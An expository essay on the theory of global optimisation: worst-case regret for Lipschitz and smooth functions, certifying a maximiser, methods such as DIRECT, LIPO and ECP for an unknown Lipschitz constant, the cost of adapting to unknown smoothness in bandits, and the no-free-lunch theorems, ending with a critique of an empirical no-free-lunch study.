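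Additive structure can greatly reduce the number of evaluations needed. Suppose the searcher knows that the ten-dimensional function is a sum of ten one-dimensional functions, one for each coordinate. The searcher can try 20 values of each coordinate while holding the others fixed, then combine the best values. This takes at most 200 evaluations. Since the slopes of the ten parts add up to at most 2, their errors add up to at most 2 × 1/40 = 0.05, the same accuracy as the grid of 10^13 points.

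### Smoother functions

A Lipschitz function may have kinks, and one might hope that smoother functions need far fewer evaluations. Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, determined the minimax rate, the rate at which the worst-case regret of the best possible strategy falls as n grows. Bull's classes have a smoothness parameter ν and a bound R on a norm that measures a function's size and roughness together. Roughly, ν is the number of derivatives one can rely on. For any finite ν the rate is

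n^(−ν/d).

To prove the lower bound, we divide the cube into 2n equal cells and put a scaled copy of the same smooth bump in each, so that no two bumps overlap. Narrowing a bump makes it rougher, so we must also lower it to keep its norm below R. The cells have sides of length (2n)^(−1/d), and the permitted height is proportional to that length raised to the power ν, which is (2n)^(−ν/d).

When any strategy is run on the function that is zero everywhere, its n − 1 evaluations and its recommendation are n points, which lie in at most n of the 2n cells. At least half of the bumps therefore contain none of these points, so even a randomised strategy misses some particular bump with probability at least 1/2. If that bump is the true function, the regret equals the bump's height with probability at least 1/2, so the expected regret is at least half that height, which is of order n^(−ν/d). Bull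 uses 2n cells because with only n + 1 the argument would guarantee a miss with probability only 1/(n + 1), which is too small to give this rate.

A simple strategy attains the same rate without needing the value of R. It spreads its inputs evenly, fits a smooth function through the outputs, and returns the point where the fitted function is highest. Because its inputs are fixed in advance, choosing inputs adaptively cannot improve the worst-case rate here either. *ECPv2* (2025), which presents an algorithm for Lipschitz functions, still uses Bull's lower bound as the standard for such methods.

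At this rate, halving the regret takes 2^(d/ν) times as many evaluations. In ten dimensions that factor is 1,024 for ν = 1, 32 for ν = 2 and 4 for ν = 5. Smoothness therefore helps greatly as n grows in a fixed number of dimensions. High dimensions remain difficult, however, because the rate leaves out a constant that may grow with d.

Krieg (2019), in *Algorithms and Complexity for some Multivariate Problems*, bounds how the number of evaluations needed grows with the dimension d for functions whose partial derivatives up to some even order r never exceed 1 in size. For a small error tolerance ε, this number lies between (c√d · ε^(−1/r))^d and (C√d · ε^(−1/r))^d, where c and C depend only on r. For a fixed tolerance, it grows like d^(d/2), which is faster than exponential.

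Krieg first proves these bounds for approximating the whole function and then transfers them to optimisation. Like the earlier result about estimating the optimal value, the transfer works for any convex and symmetric class, such as the functions with a fixed Lipschitz constant. The smallest guaranteed regret from n evaluations is at most twice the smallest guaranteed error in approximating the whole function from n evaluations, and at least as large as the smallest guaranteed approximation error from n + 1 evaluations. In the worst case, therefore, finding the maximum takes practically as many evaluations as approximating the whole function.

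The upper limit comes from recommending the maximiser of an approximation g. If g is never wrong by more than e, the true function is at most e lower than g at that point, and at most e higher than g at the true maximiser. Since g is no higher at the true maximiser than at its own, the regret is at most 2e.

The lower bound comes from running the optimiser on the zero function and recording its n inputs and its recommendation. Any other function in the class that is zero at these n + 1 points leads to the same recommendation, where its regret equals its maximum. Its negative is also zero at these points, so any approximation based on the values there must be wrong by at least that maximum for one of the two functions. When the class is convex and symmetric, no other set of outputs leaves more uncertainty than all zeros.

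### Finding a good point and certifying it

The counts so far concern the hardest function in a class. On an easier function, a search may reach a good point early, but the searcher may not be able to tell. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, therefore distinguish two counts: the evaluations needed until the recommended point's value is within ε of the maximum, and the evaluations needed until the certificate, a guaranteed upper bound on the error, is at most ε.

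The gap between the number of evaluations needed to find a maximiser and the number needed to certify it is largest on a constant function. Every input is a maximiser, so one evaluation finds one. Certifying it requires ruling out values more than ε higher anywhere in the domain, which takes a grid of about (L/ε)^d evaluations. This formula omits a factor of 2 that depends on how distance is measured. In the one-dimensional example with L = 2 and ε = 0.05, where that factor halves the count, finding a maximiser takes one evaluation and certifying it takes 20.

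The difference matters most when someone else has to rely on the result. Bachoc and colleagues mention a function from nuclear engineering that measures how close a configuration of material is to a chain reaction. A safety authority may want to know how bad the worst configuration can be, and a search that has probably found that configuration is not enough to establish this.

Knowing the function would not reduce the number of evaluations needed to certify a maximiser. Suppose an engineer knows that the function equals 0.8 everywhere, while an inspector knows only that L = 2. The engineer can name a maximiser without any evaluations, but the inspector will accept a certificate only if it holds for every function that fits the evaluations. Fewer than 20 evaluations cannot rule out a bump higher than 0.05, whichever inputs the engineer chooses. The number of evaluations required depends on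 the function, the tolerance and L, and no algorithm can certify a maximiser with fewer.

Bachoc and colleagues express this cost as an integral over the domain. Up to constant factors and a logarithm, the number of evaluations needed to certify a function f with accuracy ε is

∫ dx / (max f − f(x) + ε)^d.

The integral comes from how much of the domain a single evaluation rules out. If the value at x is Δ below the maximum, the Lipschitz condition ensures that no input within a distance of (Δ + ε)/L exceeds the maximum by more than ε. The evaluation therefore rules out a ball whose volume is proportional to (Δ + ε)^d. These balls are large where the function is low, so a few of them suffice there, but near the maximum Δ is almost zero and their radius is only about ε/L. Adding up the required density of evaluations over the domain gives the integral. Flat functions need the most evaluations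 to certify because every part of the domain is near the maximum.

In the running example with ε = 0.05, the integral is 20 for a constant function and about 4.8 for the straight-line function h. With L = 2 in one dimension, each evaluation clears an interval of length Δ + ε, so no further factor is needed. The estimate for h is similar in size to the seven evaluations in the earlier calculation, five of which the algorithm did not choose. With ε = 0.001, the integral rises to 1,000 for the constant function but only to about 13 for h.

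Pierre Hansen, Brigitte Jaumard and S.-H. Lu proved the upper bound for one dimension in 1991 and wrote that extending it to several dimensions appeared difficult. Bachoc and colleagues proved the extension thirty years later, along with the matching lower bound. For the lower bound, they hide a cone among the near-optimal inputs, as in the other proofs, but add it to f instead of to the zero function. The sum must still have Lipschitz constant L. If the steepest slope of f is L₀, the cone can have a slope of at most L − L₀, so the lower bound weakens as L₀ approaches L.

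An example shows that this is more than a weakness of the proof. Let the domain be a ball of radius 1 and the function be L times the distance from the centre, which is exactly as steep as allowed. An evaluation at the centre gives 0, which shows that the function is at most L everywhere. A second evaluation on the boundary gives L, so the certificate is zero after two evaluations. Bachoc and colleagues regard such cases as mainly of theoretical interest, since someone who does not know a function is unlikely to know its exact steepest slope. Bouttier and colleagues note that without a known L, no algorithm can stop by itself and guarantee its accuracy.

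### Restrictions on shape

A searcher may know something about a function's shape without knowing a number such as L. Suppose the function on [0,1] has a single peak, meaning that it rises strictly up to its maximiser and falls strictly after it, and the searcher evaluates it at two inputs a < b. If f(a) < f(b), the searcher can discard everything to the left of a, because a maximiser there would make the function fall from a to b. Similarly, if f(a) > f(b), the searcher can discard everything to the right of b.

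Golden-section search places the inputs so that each comparison after the first needs only one new evaluation. It starts at 0.382 and 0.618. If the value at 0.618 is higher, the interval [0.382, 1] remains. The input 0.618 is 38.2% of the way along this interval, so the next comparison can reuse it alongside a new input at 0.764. Each further evaluation shortens the interval to 61.8% of its length, so 20 evaluations confine the maximiser to an interval of length about 0.0001. The Fibonacci pattern that Kiefer proved optimal leaves a slightly shorter interval, but the searcher must fix the number of evaluations in advance.

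If the function has a single peak, the values at the five original points imply that the maximiser is between 0.25 and 0.75. A Lipschitz constant of L = 4 alone left three separate pieces of the interval, and also assuming a single peak removes the two outer ones.

Used alone, however, the assumption restricts only the location of the maximum, not its height. The function could still climb to 1,000 and come down again inside the last interval of length 0.0001, so the assumption gives no guaranteed bound on the regret. The Lipschitz condition instead limits the function's height, and it excludes a location only when that limit is too low for the maximum to be there.

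The method also does not carry over to two dimensions. We can picture the domain as a rubber sheet pinned at the evaluated inputs, with the function's values painted on it. If the peak is not at a pin, we can stretch the sheet to move the peak around the pins to any other unpinned point in the interior. The stretched function still has one peak and agrees with all the evaluations. On a line, the peak cannot move past a pin, which is why comparing function values there gives information about the peak's location.

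Concavity is a stronger restriction. A concave function lies on or above the straight line between any two of its points and on or below the continuation of that line on either side. The five evaluations are compatible with concavity, and the first three lie on a line, so a concave function must follow that line up to 0.5. Between 0.5 and 0.75 it must stay on or below the continuations of the lines on both sides, which cross at a height of 0.85. A searcher who knows only that the function is concave can conclude that the maximiser is in [0.5, 0.583] and that 0.5 has a regret of at most 0.05, compared with the certificate of 0.15 that the same evaluations gave with L = 2.

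Krieg studies a class of functions that become much harder to optimise in high dimensions once the limit on their steepness, M, reaches 2. Each function is a product of d factors, one for each coordinate, with values between −1 and 1 and slopes of at most M. If M is 2 or more, a factor can be zero on one half of its interval and still reach 1 on the other. A product of such factors is zero everywhere except in one of the 2^d corners of the cube, and an optimiser may need to try them all. If M is 1.5, a factor that is zero on half of its interval cannot exceed 0.75. The product of eleven such factors is less than 0.05, so a function with a peak above that height can have at most ten of them, whatever the dimension. Krieg proves that for M below 2 the number of evaluations needed no longer grows exponentially with the dimension.

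### How typical the worst case is

A worst-case bound describes the hardest function in a class, but the class also contains easy ones. The class of functions with L = 2 on the ten-dimensional cube includes some that increase steadily in one coordinate, some with a single broad cone, and some that are flat except for a narrow spike in one of the 10^13 cells. The count of 10^13 is correct for the class because it includes these spiked functions.

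Ranking methods by their worst case can also be misleading. Bull's method of evaluating the function at evenly spaced inputs achieves the best possible worst-case rate, even though it ignores the outputs until the end. Bull says that, on average, this is "clearly a poor method of optimization", and suggests that one might prefer a standard of comparison that makes such naive strategies look less successful.

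*Optimization of Smooth Functions with Noisy Observations* (Wang, Balakrishnan and Singh, 2018) finds that worst-case analysis gives "excessively pessimistic results" and instead studies how hard it is to optimise functions close to a given reference function. The difficulty depends on how quickly the near-optimal region shrinks as the tolerance does. For functions of four variables with two derivatives, the worst-case error after n evaluations falls like n^(−1/4), which is also the rate for estimating the entire function from noisy data. Near a reference function with a well-rounded single peak, the error falls like n^(−1/2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 evaluations near such a function and 100 million in the worst case.

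An adaptive algorithm achieves the faster rate without knowing the reference function, because it can stop sampling regions where the function is clearly too low. Random sampling over the whole domain achieves only the slower rate, even for these easy functions. Wang and colleagues thus explain why adaptive methods do much better than a grid in practice, even though their worst-case guaranteed rates are no better.

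Their analysis shows which functions are easy, but not how likely the function at hand is to be one of them. The worst-case count, (L/2ε)^d, doesn't show this either, because it depends only on L, ε and d. It would be the same whether one function in a thousand hid a narrow spike or every function did.

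## Whether the data can reveal how steep the function is

The certificates in the previous section all require a known Lipschitz constant L, which few searchers have. The evaluations set only a lower limit on L, which is 1.2 in the running example. They can't rule out any larger value, because for every L from 1.2 upwards the upper envelope passes through all five points and has Lipschitz constant exactly L.

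The certificate for recommending 0.5 is 0.125L − 0.1, which is 0.15 if L is 2 and 12.4 if L is 100. L is the only number in this formula that the data do not determine. More evaluations shrink the factor in front of L but do not remove L. Even if 1,001 evenly spaced evaluations all return the same value, a function with L = 1,000 can rise 0.5 above that value between two neighbouring inputs.

Bull notes more generally that a function can look smooth in all the data and still have a spike where it was not evaluated. No finite number of evaluations can confirm that the Lipschitz constant L is at most 2, though two can be enough to refute it.

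### Searching without a known constant

One response is to avoid choosing a value of L. The DIRECT algorithm, which Donald Jones, Cary Perttunen and Bruce Stuckman published in 1993, divides the domain into cells and evaluates the centre of each. For any given L, the most promising cell is the one with the highest upper bound, which is the value at its centre plus L times its half-width. DIRECT divides every cell that is the most promising for at least one value of L.

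Suppose the true function is h, the straight-line function from the running example. DIRECT evaluates 0.5 and gets 0.8, then cuts the interval into thirds and evaluates the two new centres, getting 0.4 on the left and 0.5 on the right. The three cells are equally wide, so the middle one, which has the highest value, also has the highest bound for every L. After DIRECT cuts that cell into thirds, the best small cell has the bound 0.8 + L/18 and the best large cell has the bound 0.5 + L/6. The small cell's bound is higher if L is below 2.7 and lower if L is above 2.7, so DIRECT divides both cells.

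A large enough L always favours one of the largest cells, so every large cell is eventually divided. The evaluated inputs are therefore dense, and the best value found converges to the maximum of any continuous function. Malherbe and Vayatis found no proof of a stronger guarantee for DIRECT, such as a bound on regret after a given number of evaluations.

Another response is to estimate L from the slopes observed so far, but relying on this estimate alone is risky. With the estimate 1.2, the five evaluations confine the maximiser to the interval from 0.5 to 0.583, and a search restricted to that interval would miss a steeper peak near 0.85. Malherbe and Vayatis's adaptive version of LIPO therefore, with a fixed probability p, evaluates an input drawn at random from the whole domain. Otherwise, it evaluates one drawn at random from the inputs that could still be maximisers if L equalled the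 current estimate. After each evaluation, it updates the estimate by computing the steepest slope between any two evaluated inputs and rounding it up to the next value on a fixed list, such as the powers of 2.

The rounding matters because observed slopes may approach the true constant without ever reaching it. With the doubling list, a function whose constant is 1.2 needs an estimate of 2, and any observed slope above 1 produces one. Malherbe and Vayatis prove that after t uniformly random evaluations (for even t) the estimate is large enough with probability at least

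1 − (1 − Γ)^(t/2),

where Γ is the probability that two random inputs show a slope above the next lower value on the list. For the function h, Γ is about 0.40, so after 20 random evaluations the estimate is large enough with probability at least 99.4%.

Adding a spike 5 high and 0.01 wide to h raises the steepest slope to about 1,000 and lowers Γ to roughly 0.00013, so the same formula guarantees a probability of only about 0.1%. Twenty random evaluations have an 82% chance of missing the spike, in which case they return the same values as they would without it. The formula is correct for both functions, but the searcher cannot tell which value of Γ to use.

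Estimating L also gets harder as the number of dimensions grows. Random inputs in a high-dimensional cube are usually far apart, and the slope between two distant points averages the steep stretches between them with the flatter ones. Malherbe and Vayatis show that the chance that the slope between a random pair of points reaches any fixed fraction of L falls exponentially with the dimension.

Adaptive LIPO converges to the maximum of every Lipschitz function. Its regret after n evaluations has a bound of order n^(−1/d), the same rate as when L is known. But this bound depends on Γ and the rounded-up value of the true L, which are unknown, so nobody can use it to choose a budget in advance.

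### Raising the constant step by step

Adaptive LIPO needs random evaluations to estimate L, which is a drawback when the budget is small. *Every Call is Precious* (Fourati, Kharrat and colleagues, 2025) presents ECP, a method that uses a trial value ε instead of an estimate of L. ECP draws a random candidate and evaluates it only if the envelope computed with slope ε is at least as high there as the best value found so far. It multiplies ε by a fixed factor above 1 after every evaluation, and also whenever it has rejected too many candidates.

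In the running example, no input passes this test when ε is 1. When ε is 1.2 or more, the inputs that pass are those that could be maximisers if L were known to equal ε, so the region that passes widens as ε grows. If ε is no larger than the true L, every input that passes could be a maximiser, but other possible maximisers may fail. Once ε exceeds L, every possible maximiser passes.

Fourati and colleagues prove that ECP also converges to the maximum of every Lipschitz function. As ε keeps growing, the test rejects fewer and fewer inputs, and the method turns into a plain random search. They also give a bound for a finite budget. In one dimension, on the interval [0,1], the regret after n evaluations is with probability 1 − δ at most

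i* · L · ln(1/δ) / n,

where i* is the number of steps that ε needs to reach L. This number grows only logarithmically with L. If ε starts at 0.01 and grows by 10% a step, i* is at most 56 for L = 2 and at most 121 for L = 1,000. But L also appears in the bound directly. For a regret of 0.05 with 95% probability, the formula requires about 6,700 evaluations if L is 2 and about 7.2 million if L is 1,000.

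A searcher with 10,000 evaluations therefore has a useful guarantee in only one of the two cases. Malherbe and Vayatis's lower bound, which covers Lipschitz functions with every value of L at once, implies that no method can remove this dependence on L. Bounds of order n^(−1/d) are compatible with this result because they hold for each L separately, and the number of evaluations needed for a given accuracy grows without limit as L increases.

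ECP did well in experiments despite these worst cases. Fourati and colleagues gave it and ten other methods 50 evaluations on each of 30 problems. ECP had the best average result, or tied for it, on 13 problems, compared with 10 for the next best method and 3 for DIRECT. This is good evidence that ECP suits functions like those in the test set, but it cannot show that a new function is like them.

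### Good performance without a certificate

When L is unknown, certificates are harder to obtain than good recommendations. If we know only that some Lipschitz constant exists, functions consistent with the data can have spikes of any height, so no finite certificate is possible. Bachoc and colleagues remark that methods that must issue certificates may be unable to adapt to an unknown constant at all.

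Statisticians have met the same division when estimating whole functions from noisy data. Locatelli (2021), in *On Adaptivity in Active Sequential Learning*, recalls that they can usually estimate a function almost as well as if they knew how smooth it was, but usually cannot state honest error margins as narrow as that knowledge would allow. An estimate may therefore be excellent without the data revealing how accurate it is.

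Finding a high point in noisy data is like estimation in this respect. The relevant measure of smoothness is the exponent α in the condition that the function at x is at most L|x − x*|^α below its maximum, where x* is a maximiser. With L = 1, a function with α = 1 can fall by at most 0.01 within 0.01 of its peak, whereas one with α = 1/2 can fall by 0.1. A larger α means a flatter peak, so a high point is easier to find.

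Hadiji (2019), in *Polynomial Cost of Adaptation for X-Armed Bandits*, gives a simple method for this problem in one dimension that needs neither α nor L. It runs one search on a grid of 2 cells, another on 4, another on 8 and so on, which makes 20 searches for a budget of a million evaluations. Together the searches use half the budget, and each recommends a point. The method uses the other half to evaluate the recommended points repeatedly, then chooses the one with the highest average. One of the grids will have about the right number of cells for the true α, and the repeated evaluations are enough to identify a point nearly as good as the best one recommended. The method's simple regret is only a logarithmic factor worse than the best rate achievable when α and L are known.

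### When every evaluation has a cost

The method just described wastes most of its evaluations on badly chosen grids. This does not matter for simple regret, which depends only on the final recommendation. It does matter to a company testing prices for a new product, an example Locatelli uses, because every day at a poor price loses revenue. The appropriate measure is then cumulative regret, the sum, over all evaluations, of the gap between the function's maximum and its value at the evaluated input. If h is the true function, the five original evaluations have a cumulative regret of 0.6 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.6, although the simple regret of recommending 0.5 is zero.

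Locatelli and Carpentier (2018) proved in *Adaptivity to Smoothness in X-armed bandits* that no strategy can adapt optimally to unknown smoothness for cumulative regret with noisy evaluations. Their proof uses a function with one broad peak and a set of other functions that each add a higher, narrow peak in some small cell.

Suppose that the broad peak has height 0.75, that the function is 0.70 in each of 1,000 small cells, and that a rival function reaches 0.80 in one of them. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so it takes on the order of 100 evaluations in a cell to detect a peak 0.1 above its surroundings. A searcher has a million evaluations and wants a cumulative regret of no more than 1,000 if only the broad peak exists. Each evaluation in a cell then adds 0.05 to the regret, so the searcher can make at most 20,000 of them, or 20 per cell on average. That is too few to detect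 a narrow peak reliably. If the searcher misses one, nearly a million evaluations each add at least 0.05 to the regret, for a total of about 50,000.

The bump argument applies here too, except that the searcher now has enough evaluations to find the bump, but using them to do so would add too much regret. Locatelli's thesis derives the consequence for two one-dimensional classes, with α = 1 and α = 1/2. For n evaluations, the best possible cumulative regret is of order n^(1/2) on the smoother class and n^(2/3) on the rougher one. Any strategy that achieves n^(1/2) on the smoother class has regret of at least order n^(3/4) on some function in the rougher class. For a million evaluations, ignoring constants, the regret on that function is about 31,600 instead of 10,000.

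Hadiji then determined how well a strategy can do without any information about α or L, and proposed an algorithm that achieves this. The algorithm starts with a fine grid for a short period. In each later period it doubles the number of evaluations and halves the number of cells, but it can also repeat its choices from earlier periods in the same proportions. The user must set one parameter, which trades off performance on smooth functions against performance on rough ones. The table shows the order of the cumulative regret for a million evaluations of a one-dimensional function, ignoring constants and logarithms. The figures for known α are higher here than for the pair of classes in the thesis, because that pair assumes that the region of nearly optimal inputs shrinks quickly and these rates do not.

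| Smoothness α | α known | α unknown, set to favour very smooth functions | α unknown, set to favour α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 31,600 | 100,000 | 46,400 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 31,600 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 2,200 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

No strategy improves on one of these settings for some α without doing worse for another. Hadiji calls the loss a "polynomial cost of adaptation" because the ratio between the columns grows like a power of the number of evaluations, not like a logarithm. The user has to choose the setting before the search begins, and that choice depends on an opinion about which functions are likely or which matter most. *Smooth Bandit Optimization* (Liu, Wang and Singh, 2020) matches the lower bound for α up to 1 with a different method that needs to know the range in which α lies. *Smoothness-Adaptive Contextual Bandits* (2019) proves a parallel impossibility theorem for decisions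 such as choosing a treatment for each patient, where the best choice depends on circumstances the searcher observes first.

Locatelli and Carpentier show that a searcher who knows the height of the maximum can adapt to unknown smoothness with only a logarithmic loss. In the example with the narrow peaks, a searcher who knew that the maximum was 0.80 would see that the broad peak reaches only 0.75 and keep looking.

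### Assuming a limit on curvature instead

Bubeck, Stoltz and Yu (2011), in *Lipschitz Bandits without the Lipschitz Constant*, obtained a positive result for cumulative regret by assuming a slightly smaller class of functions, those with second derivatives bounded in size by some number M. This bound limits how quickly the slope can change, so for any given M it excludes spikes that are both high and narrow.

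Their strategy first divides the domain into equal cells, m along each side, and evaluates random inputs in every cell. It estimates L from the largest difference between the averages of neighbouring cells, and adds an allowance for noise. Without noise, this estimate would be at most 7M/m too low and never too high. In a second phase, the strategy uses the estimate to choose the best grid for the remaining evaluations. The cumulative regret over T evaluations in d dimensions is then of order

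L^(d/(d+2)) · T^((d+1)/(d+2)),

which is the best possible order even for a searcher who knows L.

The strategy needs neither L nor M as an input, but M affects how many evaluations it takes for the guarantee to become informative. In one dimension, with one of the settings that Bubeck and colleagues suggest, the bound is uninformative until T exceeds roughly (8M/L + 1)^4.87, which is about 44,000 evaluations if M equals L and about two billion if M is ten times L. A searcher who knows only that some M exists knows that the guarantee will eventually become informative, but not how many evaluations that will take.

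Hadiji's later lower bound indicates that some further restriction, such as the smaller class used by Bubeck and colleagues, is necessary, at least in one dimension. Bubeck and colleagues had found their need for the smaller class unsatisfactory and suspected that it might be an artefact of their analysis. The bound also applies to two classes that differ only in L. If a strategy has the best possible order of regret on the class with the smaller constant, its regret on the other class is too large by a factor that grows like the sixth root of the ratio between the two constants. Bubeck and colleagues mention a method by Matthias Horn for exact evaluations that also works through increasing values of L. Its guarantee also needs an additional assumption, about how steeply the function rises near its maximisers.

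With a limit on curvature, the five exact evaluations give an upper limit for L as well as a lower one. Suppose that the second derivative never exceeds 10 in size. Somewhere between each pair of neighbouring inputs, the function's slope must equal that of the straight line joining the two points, which is at most 1.2 in size. Within a gap of length 0.25, the slope can differ from that value by at most 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. The function's slope therefore never exceeds 3.7 in size, so L is at most 3.7.

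But the five evaluations support the figure of 10 no better than they supported a value for L. The outputs at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, and a function can pass through these three points only if the magnitude of its second derivative is at least 8 somewhere. The data therefore rule out every limit on the curvature below 8 but none above 10, just as they ruled out every L below 1.2 but none above it. A searcher who assumes a limit on curvature can estimate the steepness, but only by assuming how fast the slope can change instead of how large it can be.

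## Averages over all functions: the no-free-lunch theorems

Every search method fails on some functions, and no method does better than another on average if every possible function gets equal weight. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved this in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. An algorithm that beats random search on some functions must therefore do worse than random search, on average, over the rest. Wolpert and Macready chose the name partly because similar theorems already existed for learning to predict from examples.

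### The theorem and its proof

The theorem assumes that the domain and the set of possible values are both finite. Wolpert and Macready point out that this is always true on a digital computer, which stores numbers in 32 or 64 bits. An algorithm may use all earlier inputs and outputs to choose its next input, and it may choose at random, but it never evaluates the same input twice.

The theorem states that, for any sequence of m outputs, any two deterministic algorithms obtain that sequence on the same number of functions. The two algorithms therefore have the same average score over all functions on any measure that depends only on the outputs, such as the best value found after m evaluations.

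The proof is a count. Suppose there are N inputs and K possible values, and fix an algorithm and a sequence y₁, …, yₘ. The algorithm's first input x₁ is the same for every function, and the first output is y₁ only if f(x₁) = y₁. On all functions that satisfy this condition the algorithm chooses the same second input x₂, and the second output is y₂ only if f(x₂) = y₂. By the end, the sequence has fixed the function's values at m different inputs and left the other N − m free. The number of functions that produce it is therefore

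K^(N − m).

A different algorithm would fix the values at different inputs but leave the same number of inputs free. The result extends to randomised algorithms, because running one is equivalent to choosing a deterministic algorithm at random and running it.

The ban on repeated evaluations is necessary. With four inputs and the values 0 and 1, two evaluations at different inputs find a 1 on 12 of the 16 possible functions, but evaluating the same input twice finds one on only 8.

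Averaged over all functions, hill climbing is no better than hill descending at finding high values, although Wolpert and Macready note that one might expect it to be. Suppose the inputs are 1 to 4, the possible values are 0, 1 and 2, and a searcher has observed 0 at input 2 and 1 at input 3. The function seems to rise to the right, so a climber tries input 4 and a descender tries input 1. Nine functions fit the two observations. Three of them have the value 2 at input 4, and three have it at input 1, so the climber and the descender have the same chance of finding it.

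Equal averages do not imply that two algorithms are equally good in every sense. Wolpert and Macready construct a pair of algorithms and a scoring rule for which the first algorithm beats the second by two points on at least one function but never loses to it by two points. The second algorithm makes up the difference with smaller leads on more functions.

### Sixteen functions on four inputs

There are 16 functions from {1, 2, 3, 4} to {0, 1}. We write each as its four values in order, so 0010 is the function that equals 1 only at input 3. If a searcher has evaluated inputs 1 and 2 and observed 0 both times, four functions remain possible.

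| Function | Value at 3 | Value at 4 | Maximisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 | 0 | every input |
| 0010 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 0001 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 0011 | 1 | 1 | 3 and 4 |

Given the observed zeros, inputs 3 and 4 are equally good choices for the next evaluation, since each has the value 1 on two of the four functions. They are also equally good if the searcher has to stop and recommend a point now, since each is a maximiser for three of the four functions.

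Now suppose the searcher knows that the function never decreases. Only five of the 16 functions satisfy this restriction: 0000, 0001, 0011, 0111 and 1111. Input 4 maximises all five, so the searcher can recommend it without evaluating the function.

The next table compares two fixed orders of evaluation. It gives the number of evaluations each order needs to reach a maximiser, added over the functions in each group.

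| Order of evaluation | Five non-decreasing functions | Other eleven functions | All sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 5 | 22 | 27 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 11 | 16 | 27 |

Starting from the right saves six evaluations on the non-decreasing functions and costs six on the others.

The theorem does not imply that good points are hard to find. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the average number of evaluations needed to reach a desirable input when n of the N inputs are desirable. Averaged over all functions with that n, it is

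(N + 1)/(n + 1)

for every algorithm that never repeats an input. In Kanda's search for a cell-culture recipe, N was about 200 million. If only one recipe were good enough, finding it without further knowledge would take 100 million evaluations on average. If 1% of the recipes were good enough, it would take about 100, fewer than the 143 conditions the robot tried.

### When the averages are equal

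The no-free-lunch result also holds for averages over some smaller sets of functions. A set of functions is closed under permutation if, for each function in it, it also contains every function obtained by reassigning the same values among the inputs. Writing a function on four inputs as its list of values, the set {1000, 0100, 0010, 0001} is closed, but the set of non-decreasing functions is not, because it contains 0001 but not 1000. In 2001 C. Schumacher, M. D. Vose and L. D. Whitley sharpened the theorem by proving that all algorithms have the same average performance over a set of functions, on every measure, if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

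Closure is enough because the function's values are like a shuffled deck of cards lying face down, one card per input. However many cards a player has turned over, the highest remaining card is equally likely to be in any of the remaining places. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) adds that this holds even if the player knows which cards remain. So knowing how often each value occurs does not help a searcher who knows nothing about where the values are.

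If a set is not closed, two algorithms will have different average scores over it under some performance measure. For the non-decreasing functions, we can give an algorithm one point if its four outputs are, in order, 0, 0, 0, 1. An algorithm that evaluates the inputs in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 scores a point on the function 0001. An algorithm that uses the order 4, 3, 2, 1 could score only on 1000, which is not in the set. Such a measure may be of no interest, so the theorem does not guarantee a useful advantage on a set that is not closed. Igel and Toussaint call this possible advantage a "Free Appetizer".

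They also extended the theorem to unequal probabilities. All algorithms perform equally well on every measure if and only if functions that are rearrangements of each other have the same probability. Suppose each of the four values independently has a 10% chance of being 1. The function 0000 is then far more probable than 1111, but 0010 and 0001 are equally probable. If the searcher finds zeros at inputs 1 and 2, inputs 3 and 4 each still have a 10% chance of being 1, so the searcher has no reason to prefer either.

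Closed sets of functions are rare. The 16 functions fall into five groups according to how many 1s they contain, and a closed set must include all or none of each group. Therefore 2⁵ − 1 = 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets are closed. Igel and Toussaint derive the general formula in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*. For eight inputs and two values, it gives 511 closed sets out of about 10^77, a share of roughly 4 × 10^−75.

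This tiny share is weak evidence about real problems, because nobody obtains a problem by drawing a set of functions at random. Igel and Toussaint ask whether the few closed sets might be the ones that matter in practice. Their better argument is that a limit on steepness can stop a set from being closed. Suppose a set allows neighbouring values to differ by at most 1 and contains the function with values 0, 1, 2, 3 on four inputs in a row. Rearranging the values as 0, 3, 1, 2 puts a jump of 3 between neighbours, so the rearranged function is outside the set and the set is not closed.

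In general, a set of functions is not closed under permutation if the largest jump it allows between neighbouring inputs is smaller than the difference between the highest and lowest values of one of its functions. On a fine grid, a known Lipschitz constant usually limits jumps enough to meet this condition. Igel and Toussaint show that a limit on the number of local optima can also keep a set from being closed.

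### An exhaustive test of 24 orders

*Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (Sroka, 2026) tests all 24 orders of evaluating four inputs on the same 16 functions. Sroka minimises, so a search ends at the first 0. Every order needed the same total, 30 evaluations, as the theorem requires. Sroka counts four evaluations for the function 1111, although every input minimises it. Counting one would give 27, the total in the table above. Every order also had the same average efficiency, 0.71, on a scale from 1 for success at the first evaluation to 0 for success at the last.

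Sroka then built two new benchmarks by replacing the 14 non-constant functions with sums and differences of functions from the original set. Average efficiency fell by about 0.33 on both, and the orders formed stable groups that did well on different functions. Sroka interprets these differences as local violations of the no-free-lunch theorem. The difference between benchmarks was highly significant (F = 110.68), but this test compared whole-benchmark averages, so it does not show that any order was better than another.

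A more serious problem is that many of the recombined functions were already in the original set. For example, adding 0010 and 1001 at each input gives 1011, one of the original 16. The order 1, 3, 4, 2 needs four evaluations to find the 0 in 1011, but Sroka reports three for the sum, even though it is the same function and must give the same result. This order needs one evaluation on 0010 and two on 1001, which add up to three, so Sroka appears to have added the components' scores instead of searching the new function. If so, the new rankings only reflect arithmetic on scores and are not evidence about search.

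Sroka also sampled functions from larger spaces and allowed four evaluations on each. In the smallest of these experiments, the best order did over 18% better than the worst on functions with about as many 0s as 1s. The set of all such functions is closed under permutation, because rearranging a function's values does not change how many 0s and 1s it has. Every order therefore has the same average performance over the whole set, so the gap must come from which 16 or 17 functions were sampled. The largest experiment used a sample of three functions and three orders.

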